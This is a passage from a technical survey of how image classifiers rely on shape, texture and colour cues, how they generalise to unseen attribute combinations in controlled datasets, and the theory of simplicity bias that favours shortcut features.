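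The result for people is open to doubt too. In a study with 88 participants, Kim and colleagues found that people agreed fairly well on the shape in the merged pictures but poorly on the texture (0.73 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). People may sometimes have chosen the shape because they could not make out the texture. Burgert and colleagues add that the original participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape. They also object that the merged pictures have texture across the whole background, which gives the texture label more area than the shape label, and that the textures include colours and bits of outline.

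### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues used cue suppression instead of cue conflict. They took 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, weakened one kind of information at a time, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces. A six-by-six grid also broke up smaller parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and they removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written category names.

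The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
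| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about four fifths of its accuracy when images lost their texture, but little more than a quarter when small parts were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an eye or a wheel, and have no built-in bias towards texture. Modern training more than doubled the same architecture's score on images cut into 36 pieces, but EfficientNet, a recent CNN, did not improve. The CLIP model tested, which uses a transformer instead of a CNN, came closest to the human results.

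The comparison between shape and texture is less even than the table suggests. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, whereas shuffling 36 pieces left only about 18% of the shape. Part of the difference may reflect how much of each cue they removed. They acknowledge this limit, and also that shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

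Burgert and colleagues disagree with Geirhos and colleagues partly because they define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count anything that repeats across an image as texture, so a mass of bottles is a "bottle texture". Burgert and colleagues use the word only for fine surface detail and repetitive patterns, and would count each bottle's outline as local shape. Neither study found that the older CNNs depended much on the arrangement of the whole object. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when nine pieces of the image were shuffled. Each piece was about 75 pixels wide, large enough to contain an ear or a wheel.

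Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on other kinds of image. It tended to rely more on colour in medical images, and more on texture in aerial and satellite images. The cue a CNN relies on therefore varies with the task, and a result from ImageNet may not hold for medical images. Reliance on colour could be a particular problem for tissue slides, because their staining varies.

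### Why the two designs can disagree

Preferring one cue in a conflict is compatible with being able to use the other. Suppose a network classifies circles and squares by computing

$$\text{score} = 3c + s$$

and answers "circle" if the score is positive and "square" if it is negative. Here $c$ is 1 for red, −1 for blue and 0 for grey, while $s$ is 1 for round, −1 for cornered and 0 for a shapeless blot.

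| Image | $c$ | $s$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle (as in training) | 1 | 1 | 4 | circle |
| Grey circle (colour removed) | 0 | 1 | 1 | circle |
| Red blot (shape removed) | 1 | 0 | 3 | circle |
| Blue circle (conflict) | −1 | 1 | −2 | **square** |

Removing either cue does not reduce this network's accuracy, because the other is sufficient. A suppression test would therefore show no dependence on colour, while a conflict test would give a shape bias of zero, and both results would be correct. The result of a conflict test also depends on how strong each cue is. If the circle were only faintly blue, with $c = -0.2$, the score would be 0.4 and the same network would answer "circle". This matters for style transfer, which gives no control over how much of each cue ends up in the picture.

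A suppression test is more useful when a familiar cue is likely to disappear, as when a hospital stops putting markers on its X-rays. If the cue is more likely to point to the wrong label, as when a polar bear stands on grass, a conflict test is more useful.

Kim and colleagues built new test images that isolate each cue as far as possible. They used ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. They scored each answer by where the correct label came in the network's ranking, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. By this measure, a standard ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the merged pictures. The new figure compares how well the network can use each cue when the other does not interfere, so it does not show that shape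 would win about half of all conflicts.

### Both designs on the same networks

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) applied both designs to the same small networks. The 28-by-28-pixel training images contained either a striped square or a dotted circle, so shape and texture each predicted the label perfectly. The objects varied in size and position. The background was plain, which avoids the objection about textured backgrounds. Kayyam trained each kind of network ten times and tested it on four sets of images: the original combinations, swapped combinations such as a dotted square, texture without a shape, and shape without the texture.

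Every kind of network was nearly perfect on the original combinations of shape and texture. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy fell sharply because the networks classified the images by texture. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so both tests in this experiment showed that they relied more on texture.

Kayyam concludes that texture bias comes from the architecture of CNNs and that more data will not remove it. The experiment only partly supports this. The comparison included a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other directly, and a network without convolution. Both also did better with texture than with shape, so something other than convolution must contribute. In an image this small, stripes and dots may be easier to learn than the difference between a circle and a square. The stylised training of 2018 is also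 hard to reconcile with a purely architectural explanation. Kayyam answers that such training changes a network's behaviour but leaves the underlying mechanism intact, so the bias can return when the images change.

In an informal trial reported on a web forum, a CNN that had learned to distinguish shapes in random colours began to misclassify blue rectangles and red circles after brief further training on only red rectangles and blue circles. This illustrates how a bias towards colour can return, but it is weak evidence because nobody appears to have reviewed or repeated the trial.

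Kayyam also tested a sparse CNN, which keeps only some filter outputs active. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) had already silenced all but the strongest outputs of trained CNNs and reported a stronger shape bias on the merged pictures. The strongest outputs seemed to carry most of the information about structure, and the weaker ones mainly texture. Kayyam's sparse CNN did substantially better than the ordinary one on swapped textures and on shape alone, with the same training data and loss function. But it brought no improvement on textured versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (items of clothing), so a change that shifts a network from texture to shape on one dataset may not help on another.

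### Relations between parts

A network that classifies by shape may still not represent shape as people do. People are especially sensitive to relations between parts. Sliding a mug's handle slightly down its side changes only the handle's position, and the object is still obviously a mug. Moving the handle to the top also changes its relation to the rest of the object, which then looks more like a bucket.

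Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023), in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning*, tested whether learning to classify objects makes CNNs sensitive to relations in the way people are. They altered objects in controlled ways and compared people's responses with the networks' internal representations. The number of changed relations best predicted people's responses, while the networks were equally sensitive to every kind of change. The researchers then trained networks on novel shapes whose category could be reliably identified only from relations, but this did not make the networks more sensitive to relations in general.

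*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of images for testing networks against findings from psychology. It includes a related test in which the top part of an object's silhouette or line drawing is mirrored from left to right, which disrupts the overall structure but keeps most of the local detail. People become much worse at recognising the object, whereas networks typically do about as well as before. The collection also includes a task of judging whether two shapes are the same or different. People can do this in any visual style without training, but networks often struggle when the test images differ in style from the training images.

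Some concept labels depend on relations between parts. A network could recognise "striped wing" from a small patch of the image, but "bill longer than the head" requires comparing two parts. A network trained on the second label might instead use some local feature common among long-billed birds and fail on a new species.

*A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022), however, argues that CNNs can learn spatial relations. This need not contradict Malhotra and colleagues, since a network could learn the particular relation its training labels require without becoming more sensitive to others.

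## Controlled experiments with held-out attribute combinations

Most networks in the conflicting-cue tests were trained on photographs, where nobody controls which shapes, textures and colours occur together. To find out how the training data affect generalisation, researchers instead generate images from a list of attributes. For example, a program that draws three shapes in three colours can produce nine kinds of object. Researchers train a network to report the shape and colour of some of the nine, then test it on the rest. The same program draws every image, so the lighting and labelling rules stay the same. If accuracy is lower on the held-out combinations than on new images of the familiar ones, the reason is very likely that the network never saw those combinations in training.

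Some experiments also leave an attribute value out of the training data altogether. With an ordered attribute such as size, the new value can lie between the training values (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation).

### Cubes and cylinders swap colours

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, ran an early experiment of this kind with computer-drawn scenes and questions about them, such as "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" Each scene contains three to ten objects, which vary in shape, colour, size and material. For this test, now known as CLEVR-CoGenT, the researchers made two versions of the scenes:

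| | Cubes | Cylinders | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (training) | grey, blue, brown or yellow | red, green, purple or cyan | all eight colours |
| Version B (test) | red, green, purple or cyan | grey, blue, brown or yellow | all eight colours |

Of several question-answering models trained on version A, the most accurate on questions about attributes used a CNN, a network that processes the question, and a mechanism that focuses on the relevant part of the image. Its accuracy on questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders was 85% on new scenes from version A and 51% on version B.

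Accuracy on the colour of spheres hardly changed, so the model could still recognise all eight colours. A model that chose only among the four colours it had seen on cubes would have got every cube in version B wrong. Actual accuracy was 51%, so the palettes seen in training influenced the model's answers but did not fully determine them.

The same model's accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell much less, from 90% to 81%, and the other models' accuracy did not fall. Cubes and cylinders came in both materials during training, so shape gave no information about material. New combinations of shape and colour therefore mostly reduced accuracy on colour, which shape had helped to predict.

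These models used a CNN pretrained on ImageNet, with its weights frozen. Only the later parts of each model were trained on CLEVR, so those parts must have learned the link between shape and colour. A concept model could have the same problem, because the layers after a general-purpose image encoder can still learn a shortcut.

### Cars from unfamiliar angles

CLEVR-CoGenT tests a single pattern of missing combinations. In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2022) varied how many combinations the network saw. In their example, a network has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side. It must then identify both the car and the viewpoint in a picture of the Thunderbird from the side.

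Each dataset formed a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. One cell in every row and column was reserved for testing, and networks were trained on a growing share of the remaining cells. The total number of training images stayed the same, so networks trained on more combinations had fewer images of each. One dataset had realistic computer-generated street scenes with five car models seen from five ranges of angles. Another had photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, and two more had handwritten digits that varied in position or size.

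Training on more combinations substantially improved accuracy on the missing ones, although it somewhat reduced accuracy on the familiar ones. A larger selection of viewpoints is more likely to include some close to the test viewpoint, but this cannot explain the improvement. When Madan and colleagues started with the closest viewpoints and added more and more distant ones, accuracy on the missing combinations still rose.

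They also compared a shared network, in which only the final layers are specific to category or viewpoint, with a design that uses a complete separate network for each task. Separate networks did much better than shared ones on missing combinations, and equally well or slightly worse on familiar ones. A developer who looked only at in-distribution accuracy might therefore choose the design that generalises worse. Size did not explain the difference, since a pair of small separate networks beat a shared network with eight times as many neurons. Accuracy on missing combinations also fell steadily as the two tasks shared more layers.

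To explain this, Madan and colleagues examined the neurons in the last convolutional layer. For each neuron, they averaged its activity over the images in each cell of the grid and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. They then calculated how strongly the neuron preferred one category (its selectivity $S$) and how little its response to that category depended on viewpoint (its invariance $I$):

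$$S = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}} \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}) \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S\,I}$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the neuron's average activity for its preferred category and $\bar{a}$ its average activity for the others. The highest and lowest activity for the preferred category across viewpoints are $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$. The specialisation score $\Gamma$ is high only if both $S$ and $I$ are high. For neurons that respond mainly to viewpoint, the rows and columns trade places. Two invented neurons illustrate the formulas:

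| | Neuron A: front | Neuron A: angled | Neuron A: side | Neuron B: front | Neuron B: angled | Neuron B: side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lancer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third car | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A's average activity is 0.9 for the Thunderbird and 0.1 for the other cars, so its selectivity is 0.8. Its response to the Thunderbird varies by 0.2, so its invariance is also 0.8, which gives it a specialisation score of 0.8. Neuron B has a perfect selectivity of 1 but an invariance of 0, so its specialisation score is 0. It is active only when the Thunderbird appears from the front, so it would not help a network recognise the car from the side.

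Specialisation scores and accuracy on missing combinations both rose with the number of training combinations, and both were higher in separate networks than in shared ones. Separate networks plausibly do better because a neuron cannot both respond to the category and ignore it, so the neurons in a shared network have to divide into two groups. However, this evidence is only a correlation, and more varied training could improve specialisation and accuracy independently.

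An experiment with digits in different positions gives more direct evidence that invariance matters. The networks used pooling, a step near the end that summarises each filter's output over the whole image. This makes the category output less dependent on position. When Madan and colleagues removed this step, accuracy on digits in new positions dropped to the baseline.

Some tests also used attribute values absent from training. Networks had to judge the viewpoint of four new car models and identify familiar cars from angles outside the trained range. More varied training and separate networks helped here too. But the networks only had to report the familiar attribute and ignore the new value of the other, which is easier than naming the new value.

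### New values are harder than new combinations

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested new combinations, interpolation and extrapolation on the same datasets. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods, including ordinary CNNs and networks that had already learned from ImageNet. Each model had to estimate the value of every attribute $i$, and its score was

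$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}_i}{\text{variance}_i}$$

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is what a model would get by always giving the attribute's average value. The results depended on the images as well as on the test:

| Images | New combinations | Values between trained ones | Values beyond trained ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: drawings of a coloured object in a coloured room | Mostly successful | Mostly successful | Large drop |
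| CelebGlow: computer-generated faces | Slight drop | Slight drop | Poor |
| MPI3D: photographs of objects on a robot's finger | Large drop | Large drop | Large drop |

Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easier because the wall, the floor and the object are always in roughly the same place. A network can read the wall colour from a fixed spot, whereas in MPI3D it first has to find the robot's finger. If so, success on Shapes3D is weak evidence of how well a network will generalise on bird photographs, where the bird can be anywhere in the frame.

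In another test, only one attribute took a new value. The models usually got that attribute wrong but still estimated the familiar attributes fairly well. For example, a network might misjudge the size of a heart larger than any in training and still locate it correctly.

The errors in extrapolation had a consistent direction. Schott and colleagues compared how far each estimate $\hat{y}$ and each true value $y$ were from the attribute's average in training, $\bar{y}$:

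$$r = \frac{|\hat{y} - \bar{y}|}{|y - \bar{y}|}$$

If the average size in training was 2 and a network estimates 3 for an object of size 6, then $r$ is 1/4. Nearly all values of $r$ were between 0 and 1, which means the estimates stayed too close to the training average. Models with different designs made similar errors, so averaging them would probably not help much. A concept model would probably underestimate the length of an unusually long bill, although it could still get the wing colour right.

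### Does it help to give each attribute its own coordinate?

The CLEVR experiment led Johnson and colleagues to suggest that models might need disentangled representations, in which each number in the network's internal code tracks one attribute. The code for a blue circle would then combine the colour number for blue with the shape number for a circle, even if the network had never seen a blue circle. A layer of named concepts is organised similarly, but labels determine what each number stands for.

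Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this idea with variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE learns without labels. Its encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, and its decoder tries to reconstruct the image from them. Some VAEs have an added penalty during training that encourages the numbers to vary independently. The researchers trained VAEs with different degrees of disentanglement on dSprites, a set of simple black-and-white shapes with five attributes, and left out images in three ways:

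| What the training set lacked | Example | Reconstruction of the missing images |
|---|---|---|
| One combination of all five attributes | Ellipses in the bottom right corner within one range of sizes and one range of rotations | Successful |
| Every image with a certain pair of values | Squares on the right-hand side | Failed |
| Part of an attribute's range | Any shape on the right-hand side | Failed |

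The first two tests involve new combinations, but the first is much easier. For that test, the researchers divided each attribute's range into three parts, which gives 243 combinations, and removed only one. The network had still seen ellipses in the bottom right corner at other sizes and rotations, so it could rely on very similar images. In the second test, it had never seen a square on the right at any size or rotation.

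More disentangled models did no better on any of the tests, although they made different errors. When the missing image was a square on the right, less disentangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled models drew a familiar shape there. Even when Montero and colleagues gave a decoder perfectly disentangled codes, it could not draw the missing squares.

The decoder's failure is limited evidence against the concept proposal, because a classifier does not have to generate images. When Schott and colleagues gave a small network perfectly disentangled codes for the test images, it predicted the attributes almost without error ($R^2$ of at least 0.99). The hard part is therefore producing the right code for an unfamiliar image. The disentangled models that Schott and colleagues trained did worse than ordinary supervised networks, although more disentangled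 models tended to do better than less disentangled ones (a correlation of 0.63).

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) reports how badly this can go wrong. It tested a popular kind of VAE, the β-VAE, together with a small network trained to identify shape and size from the VAE's code:

| Accuracy | dSprites | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, random test images | 82% | 96% | 91% |
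| Shape, new combinations of shape and size | 0% | 33% | 89% |
| Size, random test images | 66% | 97% | 77% |
| Size, new combinations of shape and size | 62% | 68% | 4% |

An accuracy of 0% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the small network had learned which shapes and sizes occurred together and used size to predict shape. On MPI3D, the network stayed accurate on shape but not on size. Which attribute loses accuracy therefore depends on the images, and averaging the two accuracies would hide this difference.

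Disentanglement does not solve the problem of new values either. According to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), a small amount of supervision was enough to train almost perfectly disentangled encoders, but they were still unreliable out of distribution, especially when a cube had a colour unlike any in training. They also sometimes got familiar attributes wrong, a less optimistic result than Schott and colleagues reported.

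The relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalisation is still unclear, according to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026). The paper develops methods for a more explicit representation, which stores each attribute together with its value, such as "colour" with "yellow".

### Separating the object from the background

*Lost in Latent Space* (Montero et al., 2022) offers another possible explanation for the VAEs' failures, which is that they did not separate the object from its surroundings. If a single code describes the whole image, a change to the object may disturb everything else. Object-centred models divide an image into parts, encode each part in its own "slot" and reconstruct the parts separately.

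Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, tested an object-centric model on some of the combinations that VAEs had failed on. For Shapes3D, they left out half of the colours for one shape, a pill. The object-centric model's reconstruction error on the missing pills was 9.8, compared with 180.3 for an ordinary autoencoder, and an error below 20 is usually too small to see.

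The object-centred model did less well when a familiar shape, a heart, appeared at new rotations. The researchers suspected that rotation had introduced new local features, because the dip at the top of a heart looks different at each angle. To test this, they created images of pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares. Pentominoes have straight edges and right-angled corners, so a rotation of one shape that is missing from training is less likely to contain an unfamiliar feature. A simplified object-centred model could reconstruct pentominoes at these missing rotations. It could also reconstruct three new pentominoes, although its error rose considerably when six of the twelve were missing. A new pentomino is a new value of the attribute "shape", but the model may have succeeded by recombining familiar edges and corners. The researchers trained only one model for each test, so the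 exact figures are uncertain.

The model reconstructed images accurately, but its code was much less reliable for identifying attributes in new combinations, which a concept model needs to do. A classifier using this code identified the shape of 97.7% of pentominoes in familiar combinations but only 49.9% in new ones.

By contrast, no particular shape or colour predicts the answer when a network must judge whether two shapes are the same or different. Networks often struggle with this task in an unfamiliar visual style, but vision transformers pretrained as part of CLIP could learn the task and apply it to new stimuli. A network may therefore be able to compare unfamiliar shapes even if it cannot name them.

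### Are more combinations better than more images?

Madan and colleagues varied the number of combinations while keeping the number of images fixed. Uselis and colleagues varied both. In their experiments, two attributes each have $n$ possible values, and each value appears in $k$ different combinations during training. With three colours and three shapes ($n = 3$) and two combinations per value ($k = 2$), the training set contains six of the nine combinations. Other properties, such as position, vary freely and have no labels.

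With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch was nearly perfect on the familiar combinations. On the other three, its accuracy at recognising digits, for example, fell by about 78%. But in every dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute fell much less, by between 3% and 17%. As in the β-VAE results, a new combination of two values often affects one of them much more than the other.

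Raising either $n$ or $k$ improved accuracy on new combinations. To test the effect of dataset size, Uselis and colleagues set $n = 3$ and $k = 1$ and used up to four times as many images. Accuracy on new combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones.

This is a very demanding test of whether more images help. With $k = 1$, each colour appears with only one shape, as with the red circles and blue squares, so the network cannot learn from any number of such images which output should report colour. The result shows that extra images cannot replace missing combinations, but they may still help once the combinations are varied.

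As the share of combinations in the training set grew, the networks' internal codes changed in three phases:

| Share of combinations in training | Internal code | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Even single attribute values are hard to read out | About the same as guessing |
| Roughly 25% to 75% | Attribute values can be read out almost perfectly | 60% to 80% |
| Above about 75% | The code is close to a sum of one part per attribute value | Above 90% on most datasets |

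Uselis and colleagues measured what could be read from the network's internal representation by training a simple classifier on it, using images of all the combinations, including those missing from the network's own training. In the middle phase, this classifier was almost perfect, but the network's own output layer still misclassified many new combinations. The representation contained the right information, but the output layer had not learned to use it correctly. A concept model could likewise contain the right information about a bird's wing and still output the wrong colour.

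In the third phase, the code is approximately a linearly factored representation:

$$\text{code(red circle)} \approx u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{circle}}$$

Each $u$ is a list of numbers that represents one attribute value. Changing red to blue changes the code in the same way for a circle as for a square, so an output layer that can distinguish red squares from blue squares can also distinguish red circles from blue circles. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the code is exactly such a sum, and its parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value can be enough to get all the others right. But in their experiments, networks trained from scratch developed such a code only after seeing most of the combinations, which for ten colours and ten shapes would be more than 75 of the 100.

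The accuracy figures are also slightly inflated because the researchers used the test combinations to decide which version of each network to keep. The failures are more convincing because they occurred despite this advantage, but the successes are less convincing.

Large collections of photographs fall far short of this coverage. Uselis and colleagues counted how often adjective-noun pairs appeared in the captions of the LAION-400M web collection. Most pairs did not appear at all, and even plausible ones such as "tiny seat" were rare or missing.

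They then tested whether pretrained models already had a factored code. They kept each model's weights fixed and estimated a vector for each attribute value from two combinations that included it. For some attributes, the best models identified the values in new combinations with more than 90% accuracy. CLIP was best with colour, and DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, was best with shape, size and orientation, but no model was accurate on every attribute.

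In a second test, small classifiers trained on the pretrained models' codes did better on new combinations than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but the classifiers still improved when their training data included more combinations. Pretraining therefore reduced the need for varied combinations without eliminating it, at least for these models. The experiment did not include newer large models that answer questions about images.

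### Giving each attribute its own first layer

Camposampiero and colleagues compared more than 5,000 models, including an improved version of the design that uses separate networks. On new combinations of attributes, this version beat the best ordinary design by an average of 21.38 percentage points, but it needed 300% to 600% more weights than a single network for tasks with three to six attributes.

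Their Attribute Invariant Networks (AINs) are an attempt to get most of the benefit at a lower cost. In their experiments, each attribute $i$ has its own first convolutional layer $h_i$ and its own output layer $g_i$, while a single set of layers $m$ in between serves all the attributes:

$$f_i(x) = g_i(m(h_i(x)))$$

When an AIN gets a colour wrong during training, the correction changes the first layer for colour, the shared layers and the output layer for colour. It does not change the first layer for shape, so that layer is not trained to preserve information about colour. Errors on every attribute still change the shared layers, and Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not guarantee independence.

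The experiments compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with an AIN and a separate design based on the same network. An answer counted as correct only if every attribute was right.

| | Ordinary network | AIN | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weights | None | 6.4% to 16% | 300% to 600% |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot's finger) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN (visual puzzles) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
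| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 23.43% for AINs over ordinary networks. This appears to mean percentage points, since the relative improvement on I-RAVEN alone was almost fivefold. The AIN matched the separate networks on CLEVR but did much worse than them on MPI3D. The AIN keeps the number of weights low, but the image has to pass through the shared layers once for each attribute, so a model with a hundred attributes would still take far more computation than an ordinary network.

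These figures are for new combinations of attribute values seen in training. A better way of separating attributes would not necessarily help with unseen values, on which every model in the wider comparison failed.

The comparison also helps explain why some tests of new combinations are much harder than others. Suppose a network treats size and shape as a unit, with "small cube" and "large cube" as separate categories. It can recognise a small blue cube if it was trained on small cubes in other colours, but it will fail if the training set contained no small cubes. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models were almost perfect on tests of the first kind and struggled with the second. Montero and colleagues had found the same pattern in VAEs, which could reconstruct a missing combination of five values but not a missing pair.

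Camposampiero and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse on new combinations than networks trained from scratch, unlike in the experiments of Uselis and colleagues. Camposampiero and colleagues retrained the pretrained networks on the new task, whereas Uselis and colleagues kept the pretrained weights fixed and included CLIP and DINOv2. Either difference could explain why the results differ. Training for up to 240 times as many steps did not change Camposampiero and colleagues' overall results.

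Concept models often use one network to predict all their concepts, which resembles the shared design in these experiments. The results suggest that giving each concept some layers of its own could make its predictions more reliable on new combinations. However, the experiments used only three to six attributes, and they do not show that the benefit extends to a real set of bird concepts, which is much larger and less tidy.

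### What clean images leave out

Schott and colleagues found that performance on new combinations and new values dropped as they moved from artificial to more realistic images. Most images in these experiments contain one object on a simple background. Even MPI3D, which consists of real photographs, uses the same laboratory setting throughout. A photograph of a bird, by contrast, may include branches, shadows and other birds, and a network has to find the wing before it can identify the wing's colour.

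In these experiments, the researchers also know every attribute, can produce nearly any combination and have exact labels. In nature, an attribute's appearance may depend on what it belongs to. Red looks much the same on a cube and a sphere, but a hooked bill looks different on a parrot and a hawk. Even a simple change can create new local features, as the rotated hearts show, so a test intended to use new combinations can also partly test new values. Some tests of concept models instead edit one attribute in a real bird photograph, which keeps more of the complexity of natural images.

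The gaps in the training data are also more regular than those in real datasets. Madan and colleagues removed one combination for every category and viewpoint, and they leave uneven gaps, images with several objects and objects that change shape for later work. In a collection of photographs, some combinations may occur thousands of times and others never, often because they are rare in the world. Uselis and colleagues labelled only two attributes at a time and expect that handling more would be harder.

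Small differences in method can also affect results. Camposampiero and colleagues got much better results on MPI3D than Schott and colleagues had. They could not identify the reason, because the two studies differed in their models, their image preparation, and whether the networks predicted categories or numerical values. An accuracy figure from either study is therefore a poor guide to how well a network would recombine attributes elsewhere. Comparisons within each study are more reliable, because the networks were tested on the same images and scored the same way.

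None of these experiments covers the third kind of unseen attribute, one missing from the training labels. The researchers label every attribute they ask the network to report, even when they withhold some of its values or combinations.

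## Theory: why training favours shortcuts and when unseen combinations are predictable

The controlled experiments show that a network can be perfect on familiar combinations and fail on new ones, but they do not explain why training so often produces networks that rely on the cue that fails. Mathematical models of training explain part of this for very simple networks. Other results give conditions under which the known combinations are enough to predict a missing one.

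### Two cues of unequal strength

Take the red circles and blue squares again, and reduce each image to two numbers. The first is 1 for a round shape and −1 for a cornered one. The second is 4 for red and −4 for blue. Colour gets larger numbers because it changes every pixel of the object, whereas the shape shows mainly along the outline. If the label $y$ is 1 for "circle" and −1 for "square", every training image has the form

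$$x = y\,(1, 4)$$

A linear classifier multiplies these numbers by two weights, adds the results and answers "circle" if the score is positive. Many weights fit the training images. For example, $(1, 0)$ uses only shape and $(0, 1)$ uses only colour. Suppose we want every training image to score at least 1 in the right direction (a margin of 1), with the smallest possible weights. Both kinds of image impose the same condition, $w_1 + 4w_2 \ge 1$, and the shortest vector that satisfies it is

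$$w = \frac{(1, 4)}{17}$$

A red circle then scores $1/17 + 16/17 = 1$, nearly all of it from colour. A blue circle, $(1, -4)$, scores $(1 - 16)/17 = -15/17$, so the classifier labels it a square.

Training favours small weights even without an explicit penalty on large ones. Each training step adds a multiple of $(1, 4)$, so weights that start at zero can only grow in that direction. More generally, *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) cites proofs that, if a straight boundary can separate the data, linear classifiers trained for long enough with a standard loss approach the direction of the smallest weights that achieve a fixed margin. Those weights define the max-margin classifier.

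If the training set also contains one blue circle, the weights must also satisfy $w_1 - 4w_2 \ge 1$. Adding the two conditions gives $w_1 \ge 1$. The smallest weights are then $(1, 0)$, which is the pure shape rule, so in this example a single counterexample removes the colour shortcut entirely.

### Simple rules before complicated ones

Training favours colour in the example because its numbers are larger. It can also favour a cue because the rule that uses it is simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. The boundary needs one piece if positive examples lie above zero and negative ones below, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

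In one experiment, the training data had one single-cut coordinate and 49 five-band coordinates, each of which was enough to predict the label. To find out which coordinates a network used, the researchers shuffled a coordinate's values among the test examples so that it no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the single-cut coordinate lowered the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the five-band coordinates together had no effect. The networks could learn the five-band coordinates, because they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the single-cut one.

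CNNs behaved the same way on images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four CNNs, including ResNet-50, classified these images by the digit alone. One of them, GoogLeNet, could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when there were no digits.

Shah and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer relies on a single-cut coordinate rather than a three-band one. A small calculation suggests why. Early in training, the change in a weight roughly follows the average of label times input. This product is always 1 for a single-cut coordinate that is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. If the three-band coordinate is 0 for positive examples and −1 or 1 equally often for negative ones, the products are 0, 1 and −1, which average to zero. The first steps therefore strengthen only the weight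 on the single-cut coordinate, and soon little error remains to correct.

This preference can reduce accuracy even on in-distribution images. When the simple cue was right only 95% of the time and the banded cues were always right, fully connected networks still used the simple cue alone and scored about 95%.

This is harder to apply to photographs, because nobody can count the straight pieces needed to recognise a bill. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious cues tend to be simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) define the bias more rigorously and prove that it occurs, but only for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can also do harm without any obvious shortcut, even in balanced data, if one group's images are more complex for the network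 than another's.

The more recent *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a true rule that no single linear boundary can express. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a simpler linear cue is spuriously correlated with it. The paper proves that in a two-layer network the spurious cue competes with the true rule and eventually suppresses it. This is a reason for caution about methods that keep a trained network's features and retrain only its last layer. These methods rely on the assumption that the network has learned the right features but does not use them enough, and the paper notes that this assumption has lacked theoretical support.

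### Gradient starvation

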